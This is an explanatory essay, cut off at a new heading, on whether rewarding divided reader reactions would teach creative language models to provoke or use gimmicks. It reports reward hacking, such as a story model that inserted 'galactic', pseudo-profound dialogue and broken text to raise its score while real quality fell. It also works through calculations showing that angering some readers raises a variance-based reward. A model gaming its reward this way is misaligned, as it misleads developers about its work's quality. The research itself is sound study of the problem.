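# Would rewarding divided reactions teach creative AI to provoke rather than to write well?

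## What it means to reward disagreement among readers

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write stories and poems. Developers shape that writing partly by asking people to judge it and training the model to produce more of what they liked. Developers usually merge many people's judgments into one score, so the training favours work that suits the average reader, and critics complain that the results are polished and bland. One proposed correction is to reward a model for dividing its readers, so that a story half of them love and half dislike can outscore one that everybody finds acceptable. The worry is that insults and gimmicks also divide readers, and are easier to produce than good writing.

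### How a writing model learns from readers

Training starts with a model that already writes fluent text because it has learned to predict the next word across a huge body of writing. People then judge samples of its output, either by rating them, say from 1 to 10, or by reading two stories and choosing the better one. The model produces too many drafts during training for people to read them all, so developers use the collected judgments to train a second model, called the reward model, which gives each story a score that predicts how people would judge it.

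Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Creativity*, describe a system of this kind at the Chinese company Alibaba. Professional screenwriters chose the better story in each of more than 4,000 pairs. They gave no reasons, so the researchers had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write an analysis of each pair, and kept an analysis only if its verdict matched the screenwriter's with the stories in either order. They used the remaining analyses, about 1,400, to train the reward model to reason about a pair before choosing. After further training, it agreed with human judges 68% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The score that steers the writing is therefore a fairly rough guide to what even professional readers think.

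Then comes reinforcement learning, in which the writing model produces drafts, receives scores and shifts towards whatever scored well. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares drafts within a small group:

1. The model writes several drafts for the same prompt.
2. The reward model scores each draft.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each draft's score, then divides by the standard deviation of the scores in the group.
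4. Drafts that end up above zero become more likely in future, and drafts below zero become less likely.

A draft with reward rᵢ receives the advantage Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group). The formula compares each draft only with the others in its group, so a dull draft receives a positive advantage if the others are duller.

Some recent projects do without a reward model trained on readers' judgments. *POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026) had a model write five drafts per prompt, added a human-written story to each group as a high-scoring example, and used a large commercial model to grade all six against a detailed rubric. Human taste enters through the wording of the rubric. Models trained towards the rubric's positive qualities, such as voice and atmosphere, drifted into purple prose, and the researchers had to add a deduction for overwrought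 language. This is a small case of reward hacking, a risk with any reward, in which a model raises the measured reward without improving, or while harming, what it was meant to measure.

### Why critics object to the average

A mean-preference reward is the rating or preference the reward model predicts for the average reader. Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026), in *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, call training on human preferences "an engine for promoting outputs with mass appeal". By kitsch they mean work that looks like art but aims to be widely liked, using stock emotions and a competent, conventional form. To test the idea, they took ten winning entries from a flash fiction competition and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write a counterpart to each from a short premise. Readers who did not know which story was which then picked the kitschier one in each pair. The 101 participants in the main study picked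 the AI story 59.5% of the time, and those who understood kitsch as emotionally charged writing picked it 85.1% of the time. Overall, participants still enjoyed the AI stories more.

Liking and kitsch rose together, as a critic of averages would expect. But the experiment did not vary how the model was trained, so it can't show that preference training produced the kitsch. Klinge and colleagues also blame next-word prediction, which favours common phrases and feelings before any reader has voted.

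*Why AI writing is mid*, an Interconnects essay by a researcher who trains language models, argues that "aggregate preferences suppress quirks." The essay's other explanations have little to do with averaging. Style competes with helpfulness and honesty for weight in training, good prose takes longer to read, companies want neutral models, and there is not much money in fiction. If those causes account for most of the blandness, replacing an average with a measure of spread would leave much of it in place.

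The sameness is easy to document. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked each of 25 models 50 times to write a metaphor about time. The answers formed two main clusters, a large one around time as a river and a smaller one around time as a weaver. The paper leaves the cause open, but its candidates include training data and preference training. Some critics go further and argue that reward models that favor a single aesthetic narrow art itself.

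### The variance reward and what it could favour

A variance reward rises with the spread of readers' ratings. Its usual form would be

reward = μ + λσ

where μ is the mean rating of a story, σ is the standard deviation of its ratings (roughly, how far a typical reader sits from the mean), and λ is a number that the developer chooses. Setting λ to zero gives back the mean-preference reward. As λ grows, division counts for more. An extreme version would drop the mean altogether and pay for σ, or for its square, the variance. This σ is separate from the standard deviation in the GRPO formula, which measures how much the scores of different drafts vary. The σ here measures how much readers differ over one draft.

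Readers can split for several reasons, and three terms keep them apart:

- Provocation is content that a writer or model includes because it will anger, offend or shock part of the audience.
- A gimmick is a cheap, repeatable device that draws a strong first reaction and adds little to the work. A twist ending bolted onto every story would be one.
- Ambitious work attempts something difficult or new, and divides readers for that reason.

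A book can be both ambitious and provocative. The three definitions depend on why readers disagree, which ratings alone don't show. A work that fits any of them can be polarizing, meaning that its ratings gather at both ends of the scale.

Suppose ten readers rate four imaginary stories from 1 to 10.

| Story | Ratings | Mean | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, competent | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 6.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
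| B, ambitious | 10, 10, 10, 9, 8, 5, 4, 4, 3, 3 | 6.6 | 8.44 | 2.91 |
| C, offensive | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 4.5 | 12.25 | 3.50 |
| D, offensive, with a devoted faction | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 10, 10, 10 | 3.7 | 17.01 | 4.12 |

Ranking by mean score puts B first and D last. Ranking by variance alone reverses the order of B, C and D. The top story is then the one that received the lowest possible mark from seven in ten readers, and the competent story, which nobody disliked, drops to last place.

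Mixing the two measures helps, up to a point. With λ at 1, the scores are 7.0 for A, 9.5 for B, 8.0 for C and 7.8 for D. B wins by a clear margin, but both offensive stories, C and D, score higher than the competent one, A. Once λ passes about 2.4, D also scores higher than B.

GRPO makes every draft that scores above the group's average more likely, not only the top one. With λ at 2, A, B, C and D score 7.5, 12.4, 11.5 and 11.9, for an average of 10.8. B still scores highest, but the update would also make C and D more likely and would discourage only A. The numbers are invented, and different ones would change these thresholds.

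The same table is a little awkward for critics of the mean, since B, the ambitious story, already has the higher mean, though only by a tenth of a point. If B's three 10s were 9s, its mean would fall to 6.3, below A's. With ten readers, the margin of error on B's mean is close to a full point, so a new set of readers could easily reverse the order. An average neither rewards nor penalizes disagreement itself, so how an ambitious story ranks depends on how many readers admire it and how strongly.

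### How far tastes explain the split

The example treats the ten readers as interchangeable, but real readers fall into recognisable groups. In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) asked whether these groups explain why studies of AI fiction contradict each other. They pooled five existing datasets, with 1,471 stories and 101 readers, and measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, vocabulary range, topic variety and swings in sentiment. They then trained a classifier for each reader to predict which of two stories that reader would prefer, and recorded which features each classifier relied on.

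The readers fell into two clusters. One, mostly lay readers, gave weight to readability, sentence structure and rich vocabulary. The other, mostly critics and professional writers, gave more weight to variety of theme, rhythm, rhetoric and emotional movement. The clustering algorithm had no information about the readers' professions, which makes the match with expertise more convincing.

The datasets also differed widely in how often readers favoured the AI text. Business students did so in 57.59% of cases and literature students in 22.95%. In two datasets with expert judges, the figures were 13.12% and 2.16%. Taste may not explain the whole drop, because the experts also saw stronger human writing. The business students compared a small language model with average writers, while the experts compared larger models with the novelist Patricio Pron in one dataset and with stories from *The New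 Yorker* in the other. Each dataset had essentially one type of reader, so the design can't separate the effect of the readers from the effect of the texts. Marco and colleagues acknowledge that their data show associations and that isolating causes would take experiments.

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) fills part of that gap by studying both types of reader. In the study, 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers chose between human and AI excerpts. When the models worked from prompts and examples, without extra training, the trained readers strongly preferred the human writing, while general readers chose the AI excerpts for writing quality in 50% to 62% of trials, depending on the model. The trained readers also agreed with one another more about writing quality, scoring 0.41 on a scale where 0 is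 chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.08 for the general readers.

Taste does divide readers, and this causes a problem for a variance reward even when nobody is offended. Suppose five lay readers give a smooth, sentimental story 8 and five critics give it 3. Its standard deviation is 2.5, not far below the ambitious story's 2.9. With a mixed panel, the reward would therefore give a fairly high score to the kitsch it was supposed to discourage. And if general readers barely agree about anything, much of the measured spread will be there whatever the model writes.

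### What reward models do with a split vote

A variance reward also needs a reward model that can predict when readers will disagree, which ordinary reward models can't do. The main early evidence comes from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which examined the individual votes behind two datasets of chatbot answers, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting slight preferences and ties. Developers commonly reduce such votes to the majority choice and treat the minority as noise.

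This leads to false confidence when annotators disagree. One reward model trained on merged HelpSteer2 ratings scored the two answers in a pair an average of 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on the winner. The gap was still 1.22 points when they disagreed, and 1.34 when each answer had at least one annotator who strongly preferred it. It was 0.86 for pairs that most annotators had called a tie, so the model treated disputed pairs more like clear wins than like ties. Using a language model as the judge did not help. On MultiPref, it declared a winner in 73.8% of the disputed pairs and 73.1% of the agreed ones.

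Their remedy is a reward model that predicts a distribution for each answer, with a mean and a variance. Together, two answers' distributions imply a probability for each possible vote. A difference of under half a point counts as a tie, up to one and a half points as a slight preference, and anything beyond that as a strong preference. Training adjusts the means and variances until the implied votes match the real ones. This model is almost exactly what a variance reward would need, since it supplies both μ and σ.

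The mean-and-variance model detects disagreement only moderately well. AUROC, a standard measure of detection, is the chance that a detector ranks a disputed pair above an undisputed one, with 0.5 for guessing. Ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49. The mean-and-variance model reached 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and it picked the preferred answer as well as the ordinary models did. A variant that predicts the share of readers giving each rating from 1 to 5 reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. These predictions may be accurate enough for setting aside doubtful examples, which is the use Zhang and colleagues had in mind. They look weak as a target for reinforcement learning, because training would reward the writing model for text that raises the predicted variance even if it doesn't divide actual readers.

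Zhang and colleagues sorted a sample of disputed pairs by hand into ten causes of disagreement, grouped under unclear requests, style, refusals and errors. A pair could have several causes. Length was the most frequent, at 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Layout accounted for 20% and 32%, unclear requests for 20% and 22%, and factual or other errors for 14% and 24%. Aesthetic taste, the cause that defenders of divisive art care about, accounted for 14% and 22%. For example, when the request was for a refried beans recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky", annotators liked different nonsense. Most of these requests had nothing to do with fiction, and taste presumably matters more when people judge stories. Still, rewarding spread in votes like these would mainly encourage odd lengths and odd formatting.

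Jiang and colleagues later tested a larger set of reward models and AI judges on open-ended requests, many of them creative, with 25 human ratings for every answer. The models' scores tracked the average human rating much less well on the answers that divided people most. A variance reward would therefore push a writing model towards the drafts for which the estimate of μ is least reliable, even if σ were estimated accurately.

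### The missing experiment

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have trained a creative model to increase the spread of its readers' ratings. Repeated searches found only related work. Zhang and colleagues built the distributional reward model but left training a language model on it to future work.

The closest formula, from *DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), penalises disagreement. The method chooses among finished drafts with a rule that, in simplified form, maximises μ − λσ, where μ is a draft's mean rating and σ is the spread of its ratings. It reduced disagreement while keeping average quality competitive. Part of the justification is statistical, and it also counts against rewarding variance. The error in an estimated mean grows with σ and shrinks only with the square root of the number of ratings, so a draft whose ratings spread twice as widely needs about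 four times as many readers to estimate its average equally well. Rewarding σ would therefore favour the drafts whose quality is hardest to measure.

Two other lines of work sound similar but don't test rewards for disagreement among readers. Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, train models to give more varied stories for one prompt, but every one of those stories could please every reader. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, add a bonus for disagreement, which made learning more efficient. But that disagreement is between several copies of a reward model, on tasks for a simulated robot arm, and it reflects what those copies have not yet learned. More human feedback would reduce it, whereas readers who want different things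 from a novel can keep disagreeing however much feedback is collected.

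## The case that models would learn to offend and to use gimmicks

Under a variance reward, a story can raise σ, the standard deviation of its ratings, by delighting some readers or by driving others away, and driving readers away takes much less skill. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already writes sometimes. A model would probably produce insults and gimmicks long before it produced a difficult, original story, and training would then converge on them.

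### When it pays to anger a reader

A little calculus shows how the reward treats each reader. If one of n readers changes a rating r by a small amount δ, the reward μ + λσ changes by about

(δ / n) × [1 + λ(r − μ) / σ]

Inside the brackets, the 1 comes from the mean and the rest comes from the spread. For a reader who rates the story above its average, both parts are positive, so pleasing that reader more raises the reward. For a reader who rates it below that average, the second part is negative, and it outweighs the first once the rating r is more than σ/λ below the mean μ. Past that point, the reward rises if the reader likes the story even less.

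B, the ambitious story in the earlier example of four stories, had a mean rating of 6.6 and a standard deviation of 2.9. With λ at 1, the turning point is 3.7, so angering the two readers who gave B a 3 would raise its total score. Suppose the model adds a jibe at people like them, both lower their ratings to 1, and the other ratings stay the same. The mean falls to 6.2, but the standard deviation rises to about 3.5, and the total score goes up from 9.5 to 9.7. With λ at 2, the turning point rises to about 5.1, so offending any of the five readers who gave B a 5 or less would raise the score. The reward therefore still favours provocation after a model has learned to write ambitious stories.

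As long as the formula includes the mean, raising high ratings still increases the score more than lowering low ones. If B's 9 and 8 both became 10s, the score would rise by about 0.5, compared with about 0.15 for the jibe. A reward for variance alone would favour neither change over the other. But it is easier to turn a 3 into a 1, which takes only a sentence, than to raise an 8 to a 10, which takes better writing. An upper-tail reward, which counts only the most favourable ratings, would not increase when low ratings fell.

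### Why a small bonus can be enough

The ranking of the four stories depends on λ. Story A was competent and nobody disliked it, story C was offensive and split readers evenly, and story D was offensive and had a small group of devoted readers.

| λ | Ranking, highest score first |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.67 | B, A, C, D |
| 0.67 to 0.77 | B, C, A, D |
| 0.77 to 1.3 | B, C, D, A |
| 1.3 to 2.4 | B, D, C, A |
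| 2.4 to 3.5 | D, B, C, A |
| Above 3.5 | D, C, B, A |

C overtakes A once 4.5 + 3.5λ exceeds 6.5 + 0.5λ, at a λ of about 0.67. It overtakes B only above about 3.5, and by then D already ranks first. If a developer set λ at 1, the ambitious story would rank first by a wide margin, and a supporter of the reward could reasonably ask what the problem is.

A high rank for B helps only a model that writes drafts like B. Without B in the table, A ranks first until the bonus reaches 0.67, C from there to about 1.3, and D after that. A model that never produces an ambitious draft has nothing better than C to learn from, and a modest bonus is enough to make it learn from C.

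The way GRPO compares drafts makes this worse. Suppose a model writes eight drafts for one prompt, seven like A and one like C, with λ at 0.7. Each A scores 6.85 and the C scores 6.95. GRPO divides each score's distance from the group's mean by the standard deviation, which is only about 0.03, so C gets an advantage of 2.6 and each A gets −0.4. With λ at 3, C leads by seven points instead of 0.1, but the standard deviation grows by the same factor, so the advantages don't change. A lone offensive draft therefore gets the same large advantage at any λ above 0.67.

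A lone B among seven As also gets 2.6. Because of the division, B's higher score gets it more reinforcement than C only when both appear in the same group. So while both are rare, the more common one gets more reinforcement overall. If a model writes an offensive story once in 50 drafts and an ambitious one once in 1,000, about 28% of 16-draft groups would contain an offensive story and under 2% an ambitious one. Even in a group that contains both, C can still be reinforced. With λ at 1 and eight drafts, one of them a C and the rest As and Bs, C scores above the group average unless at least three are Bs.

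Some developers leave out the division, so a narrow lead gives only a small push and a B gets a larger push than a C. This is better for ambitious writing, provided that the model produces ambitious drafts at all. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a method that counts a narrow win as much as a wide one. It picks one draft at random as a reference and gives each draft +1 if an AI judge prefers it to the reference and −1 otherwise.

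The argument therefore depends on how often a model writes each kind of story before training starts, which nobody seems to have counted. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) offers one discouraging sign. It tested two ways of making a model's stories less predictable, and both also produced incoherent stories often enough to fail a quality standard set in advance. There is better evidence on how readily models produce offensive text, and most of it comes from research on jokes.

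### Evidence from jokes

A joke can get a laugh through wit or insult, so humour is a reasonable place to test critics' fear that models would learn to offend instead of writing well. In *Engagement Undermines Safety*, Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues (2025) gave six open models the openings of 10,000 jokes from Reddit and asked for punchlines. The models came from the OLMo, Llama and Mistral families and had 7 to 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Each model wrote five punchlines per opening from a plain request, and others in the style of 50 famous comedians. Together, the models produced about 15 million punchlines.

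The researchers measured three things about each joke, and measured each of them in two ways:

- For humour, they trained a model to predict how many upvotes a joke would get on Reddit. They also had a language model label each joke as not funny, amusing or hilarious.
- For stereotypes, they used a specialised classifier and a language model's label on a three-point scale.
- For toxicity, meaning hateful or abusive content, they used another specialised classifier and another three-point label.

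Dogra and colleagues then kept the punchline with the highest humour score out of each five, as a simple system for maximising funniness would. Among these, the more stereotyped or toxic jokes tended to score higher. They put the gain at 10% to 21%, but those figures are for the models with the largest effects. Averaged over all six models, the gain was about 7% for stereotypes and 6% for toxicity.

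The language model's labels showed a larger gap. It labeled 80.9% of the strongly stereotyped jokes hilarious, compared with 68.7% of those without stereotypes. It gave the same label to about 62% of the harmless jokes, 90.5% of the mildly toxic ones and 83.0% of the severely toxic ones. A model trained to earn this label would do best with mildly toxic jokes and slightly worse with severely toxic ones.

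When the researchers told two of the models to complete the joke "without being offensive", the share of completions labelled stereotyped fell from 60.9% to 51.6% for one and from 60.9% to 43.9% for the other. The share labelled toxic hardly changed, falling from 48.2% to 46.3% and from 27.1% to 26.1%, respectively. If those labels are right, the models produced many offensive drafts without any encouragement. A variance bonus would do the most damage when such drafts are already common.

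But the labels may not be right. On the same jokes from the plain request, the toxicity classifier flagged 70.9% and the language model flagged 34.6%, so at least one of them must be a poor guide to what would offend a reader. The openings were also a biased sample. Dogra and colleagues took them from jokes that a classifier had marked as stereotyped, then removed any opening that contained a stereotype itself. That left innocent-looking openings from jokes that went on to use a stereotype, so the rates are weak evidence about jokes in general, and weaker evidence about stories.

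The study's human evidence is weaker. It comes from an older dataset in which people judged whether satirical headlines by three models were funny. For GPT-4, 20.5% of the headlines that people found funny contained stereotypes, compared with 9.1% of the unfunny ones, but these percentages represent only 8 headlines out of 39 and 5 out of 55. The other two models showed smaller gaps in the same direction. Toxicity followed no consistent pattern. The funny headlines were slightly more toxic for two models and less toxic for the third. The language model used to measure toxicity also flagged more than 80% of the serious headlines used as a starting point, so its results for the satirical ones aren't very informative.

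So the strong result is about automatic humour scores, which are poor stand-ins for an audience. The upvote predictor's scores correlated with real upvotes at only about 0.5. Language models do worse on some kinds of comedy. *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (2025) found that three leading models' ratings of oogiri, a Japanese game of improvised funny answers, correlated with human ratings at just 0.17 to 0.27.

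Automatic scorers may also have learned a crude association between offence and jokes. *Recognizing Humor and Offense with Prompting* (2022) traced which training examples had most influenced a humour detector's decisions. The ten most influential examples had an average offence score of 1.39 when the text being classified was a joke and 0.45 when it wasn't, compared with 0.64 for the training set as a whole. A writing model trained on a scorer's ratings gets no feedback from an audience, so if the scorer treats offence as a sign of humour, the model will learn to offend even if people don't laugh.

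### Whether offence really divides people

All of this concerns average funniness, but a variance reward favours disagreement, and the critics assume that offensive material produces plenty of it. The most direct test so far gives them little support. For *SemEval-2021 Task 7*, Meaney, Wilson and colleagues (2021) collected 10,000 short texts from Twitter and a joke collection and had 20 Americans aged 18 to 70 rate each one for humour and offence. They called a joke controversial if the variance of its humour ratings was above the median.

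In this dataset, the correlation between offence and controversy was 0.07, too weak to distinguish from chance. More offensive texts were rated less funny, with a correlation of −0.16 overall and −0.42 in the joke collection, where the researchers had deliberately looked for jokes at the expense of particular groups. If stories worked the same way, an offensive draft would get a lower average rating (μ) and almost no increase in disagreement (σ), so a small variance bonus would not favour it.

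The critics can reply that the annotators rated humour and offence separately, so someone could call a joke both funny and disgusting. A reader who gives a story one overall mark has to combine the two, and people probably combine them differently. The humour ratings also left out annotators who didn't see a text as a joke, which may have removed some of the most hostile reactions. Finally, a correlation across ordinary tweets describes typical offensive jokes, whereas a model in training would search for the unusual ones that split an audience. That last reply is plausible, but nobody has checked whether training would find such jokes.

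There is also some evidence of the kind of split the critics have in mind. *Don't Take it Personally* (2022) analysed more than 120,000 humour ratings by age and gender. Among men, a joke's general offensiveness had almost no relationship with how funny they found it. Offence lowered older people's humour ratings more than younger people's. When offence has no effect on one group's ratings but lowers another's a lot, the ratings spread out. The overall correlations were small, though, at −0.13 for general offence and −0.19 for personal offence. On this evidence, C's division into five 1s and five 8s looks like an extreme case.

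Dogra and colleagues also measured how predictable each punchline was for the model that wrote it. For the three OLMo models, the stereotyped punchlines were slightly more predictable than the others. Offensive jokes that rely on stereotypes are clichés too, so a model could become more offensive without becoming less formulaic.

### Gimmicks under an ordinary reward

The evidence on gimmicks is stronger because it comes from actual training. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to write short stories. The model wrote 16 drafts for each prompt, a reward model scored them, and a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation used the scores to update the model. The reward model came from *LitBench* (2025) and was trained on story preferences from Reddit.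 It had matched people's preferences on 78% of LitBench's test pairs, but on only about 60% of pairs of newly generated stories.

Training ran for 200 steps. To check whether the stories were improving, Baldo and colleagues used a separate benchmark in which another language model marks 96 stories against 22 criteria. The reward kept climbing, but the benchmark score peaked at 58.9 out of 100 and had dropped to 54.8 by the last step. By then, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt had asked for. The share of the model's notes to itself before a story that named the Reddit forum the prompts came from also rose from 1% to 59%, although the reward model didn't score the notes.

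In a second run, the researchers added penalties that changed as training went on:

1. Every five steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, read 32 drafts with their scores and looked for faults that the reward model seemed to favour.
2. If it found a new one in drafts for at least two prompts, it wrote a description of the fault.
3. A smaller model checked every later draft against the current list, and each fault cost the draft half a point of reward.
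4. A penalty lapsed when none of the drafts in a step triggered it.

The resulting list of 15 entries reads like a catalogue of gimmicks. The first, at step 10, was "circular pseudo-profound dialogue", in which characters trade dramatic lines that contradict each other or go nowhere. Later entries included stakes that grow to cosmic scale, sentimental epilogues piled on after the ending, villains who change sides after one short speech, and a final twist in which the hero's guilty secret turns out to have saved many lives.

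With the penalties, the benchmark score peaked at 62.1 and finished at 60.5. The reward model scored these stories lower than those from the first run, which fits the idea that it had been rewarding the tricks. But GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and marked the benchmark, so it may have given stories higher marks simply because they lacked the faults it had picked out. In a parallel experiment on counselling conversations, the team repeated the marking with two other models and got the same result, but they didn't do this for the stories. In that experiment, they also retrained the reward model on about 15,000 extra comparisons that exposed the known tricks, and the counselling model learned other tricks, most of them new.

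An ordinary mean-preference reward, not a variance reward, produced the model that kept writing about galaxies. Jia and colleagues describe how writing models trained on ordinary preferences also add long explanations of how perfectly the text meets the request, even when it doesn't. So the critics can't treat gimmicks as a danger specific to rewarding division. The question is whether a variance reward would produce more of them than ordinary rewards already do.

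One cause of gimmicks would be the same under both rewards. A gimmick depends on a strong first reaction, and a reward model that reads one story at a time will score a twist as highly the thousandth time as the first, while a human reader would have grown tired of it. Baldo and colleagues make a similar point about a counselling model that came to begin about 60% of its replies with "Okay", which is irritating only when repeated.

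### Why a variance reward could make gimmicks worse

Gimmicks can work on people as well as on reward models. In *Bullshit makes the art grow profounder* (2019), Turpin, Walker and colleagues showed 200 students computer-generated abstract images, some with titles, such as "The Deaf Echo", that a program had assembled at random from words common in the art world. On a scale from 1 to 5, the students rated the untitled images 2.31 for profoundness and the titled ones 2.60. In a second study, plain titles like "Canvas 8" made no difference.

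A third study included abstract works from the Museum of Modern Art, which provide a rough benchmark for the trick's effect. Without titles, the museum pieces scored 2.76 for profoundness and the computer-generated images 2.05. Random titles raised the computer-generated images to 2.34, closing about 40% of the gap. Turpin and colleagues call this a strategy for gaining prestige with little effort. They tested only students, asked only about profoundness, and leave open whether art experts would respond the same way. The titles also raised the average rating, so an ordinary reward would encourage the trick too.

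The work of the literary theorist Sianne Ngai suggests that gimmicks also divide people. Ngai (2020) says we call something a gimmick when we can't tell if it is a wonder or just a trick. It seems to work too little, because it saves effort, and too hard, because it strains for attention. According to LSE's *Book Review* (2020) of her *Theory of the Gimmick*, calling something a gimmick depends on the idea that somebody else disagrees and has fallen for it. If she is right, a device that people call a gimmick usually has admirers as well as scoffers, so a mixed panel of readers would split over it.

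Suppose half of the readers find a twist ending ingenious and give the story 8, while the other half find it contrived and give it 4. The mean is 6 and the standard deviation is 2. Under a mean-preference reward, the story scores below the competent A, which has a mean of 6.5, so training would discourage the twist. With a variance bonus, it scores above A once λ passes 0.33, about half the value that the offensive C needs. The ratings are invented, but the reason for the result is general. A gimmick annoys people less than an insult does, so it lowers the mean less and still earns a bonus for dividing readers. On these numbers, a cautious developer who set λ at 0.5 to avoid rewarding offence would still reward twist endings.

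Ngai's account only partly supports the critics. If we can't tell a gimmick from a wonder, some of the devices that half the audience dismisses will be wonders, and a reward that punished all of those devices would discourage the wonders too. Baldo and colleagues faced a version of this problem and had to instruct the penalty writer to be conservative, because some patterns that score well are simply good writing.

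### When strange text looks divisive

A variance reward may add a fault that an ordinary reward doesn't have. During training, σ is a prediction, and it can combine real disagreement among readers with the reward model's uncertainty about unfamiliar text, which has nothing to do with taste. Statisticians call the first aleatoric uncertainty and the second epistemic uncertainty.

The two are easy to mix up in practice. Suppose a developer trains several copies of a reward model, as Liang and colleagues did, and each copy predicts both a mean and a variance for readers' ratings. The combined spread is then

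total variance = average of the predicted variances + variance of the predicted means

The first term stands for disagreement among readers, and the second for disagreement among the copies. Suppose five copies all correctly predict a mean of 6.6 and a variance of 8.4 for the ambitious story B. The total is 8.4. Then they score a page of near-gibberish that real readers would all rate 1. Each copy predicts that readers will broadly agree, with a variance of 1, but the copies predict means of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. The variance of those means is 8, so the total is 9, and the gibberish appears more divisive than B.

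Training would push a writing model toward such pages. Baldo and colleagues found that even an ordinary reward model gave them high scores. By step 15, the penalty writer had identified high-scoring stories with stray Chinese characters and broken phrases in the middle of sentences. A bonus for σ could reward the same fault a second time.

Engineers usually treat disagreement among networks and disagreement among human annotators as warnings. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures the two separately and lowers the reward for each, on the reasoning that a reward is more likely to be wrong where either is high. A variance reward would instead increase with disagreement among annotators, and its designers would need to make sure that disagreement among the networks was not counted as well.

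It is doubtful that current methods can distinguish disagreement among judges from unfamiliar text. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) tested several designs by reversing some of the preference labels in the training data, to imitate inconsistent judges, and by feeding the models text from unfamiliar domains. Two of the designs gave much the same uncertainty in every domain, so they did not detect unfamiliar text. The paper's proposed design responds to both inconsistent labels and unfamiliar text. That makes it useful as a general warning but a bad measure of taste, since either could cause a high value. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of such methods from ETH Zurich, concludes that they remain poorly understood and that developers have adopted them without testing them thoroughly against one another.

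Predicting genuine disagreement from text alone is also hard. Meaney and colleagues invited teams to predict whether jokes would be controversial. 36 teams entered, and the top-ranked system was right 49% of the time on this two-way choice. Those systems date from 2021, and newer models may do better.

The best evidence on the other side comes from *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), which trains a reward model to predict a distribution of scores for each answer. It compares these distributions with repeated human ratings from HelpSteer2, one of the datasets of chatbot answers that Zhang and colleagues used. The human ratings often fell into separate clusters, some at opposite ends of the scale, and the predicted distributions were more likely to have several peaks where people disagreed more. A reward model can therefore learn something about real division, at least for text like its training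 data. A story model trained with a variance reward would produce stories less and less like that data, so the developers would need fresh human ratings throughout training.

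## The case for art that divides and offends

Some artists and researchers think that caution does creative models more harm than provocation would. They argue that models produce dull work because developers have trained out whatever might disturb somebody, and that disturbing people is part of what art does. *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026) makes this case about image generators and calls the current approach "aesthetic authoritarianism". Comedians have made a similar case about jokes, and philosophers have long argued over whether a work can be better because it is immoral. None of them proposes rewarding divided reactions, but their arguments are the best reasons for doing so.

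### What image models do when someone asks for ugliness

Image generators learn from reward models much as writing models do, so a reward for average taste could narrow what both produce. Guo and colleagues tested this by asking for pictures that most people would not find attractive. For each of 300 plain photo captions, they randomly picked two to four faults, such as poor lighting or a gloomy mood, from a guide that tells human raters what counts as a bad image. A language model then rewrote the caption to request those faults. One rewritten caption described a dim street with a barely visible red bus that evokes loneliness and anxiety. Ten image generators then drew both versions of every caption.

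The researchers gave each reward model the rewritten caption and both pictures, and checked which picture it scored higher. They compared the result with a large language model's choice of the picture that fitted the caption better. The language model's choices agreed closely with human choices.

| Model | Trained on people's preferences? | Chose the fitting picture |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP | No | 96.5% |
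| CLIP | No | 91.3% |
| PickScore | Yes | 85.1% |
| HPS | Yes | 83.5% |
| ImageReward | Yes | 76.2% |
| MPS | Yes | 70.6% |
| HPSv2.1 | Yes | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | Yes | 38.1% |

BLIP and CLIP, which are small, older models that only match pictures to text, could handle the captions. The captions therefore can't have been too hard to understand, and HPSv3 must have scored conventional beauty above faithfulness to the request. Each later HPS model did worse than the one before. But PickScore did about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which agreed with the yardstick 85.3% of the time, so preference training doesn't always do this much damage.

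The generators differed just as widely. DanceFlux is a version of the Flux generator trained further to make pictures that are generally beautiful and match the prompt. On about 64% of captions, its second picture showed the requested faults no better than its first. When the caption asked for ugliness, the average HPSv3 score of its pictures fell only from 13.9 to 12.8, while the average for Google's Nano Banana fell from 12.1 to 2.7. Nano Banana could therefore produce attractive pictures by default and ugly ones on request, without any reward for dividing viewers.

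Flux Krea, which its developers trained towards their own team's taste instead of a general standard, performed best in the Flux family. One particular taste might therefore be a better target than an average of many. But Guo and colleagues point out that Krea might have done better only because it started from a rawer version of the model.

In a separate test of emotion, presented at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, Guo and colleagues edited pictures of faces to show different feelings. When the prompt asked for anger, the reward model HPSv3 still preferred the happy face 81% of the time. They also asked for images of protest against war, pollution and inequality. Krea's images kept the criticism, while DanceFlux's turned it into something polished. In one comparison, HPSv3 preferred the DanceFlux version in all 20 pairs. If reward models for fiction behave the same way, a model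 could learn to soften an angry story even when the reader had asked for anger.

### Low scores for famous paintings

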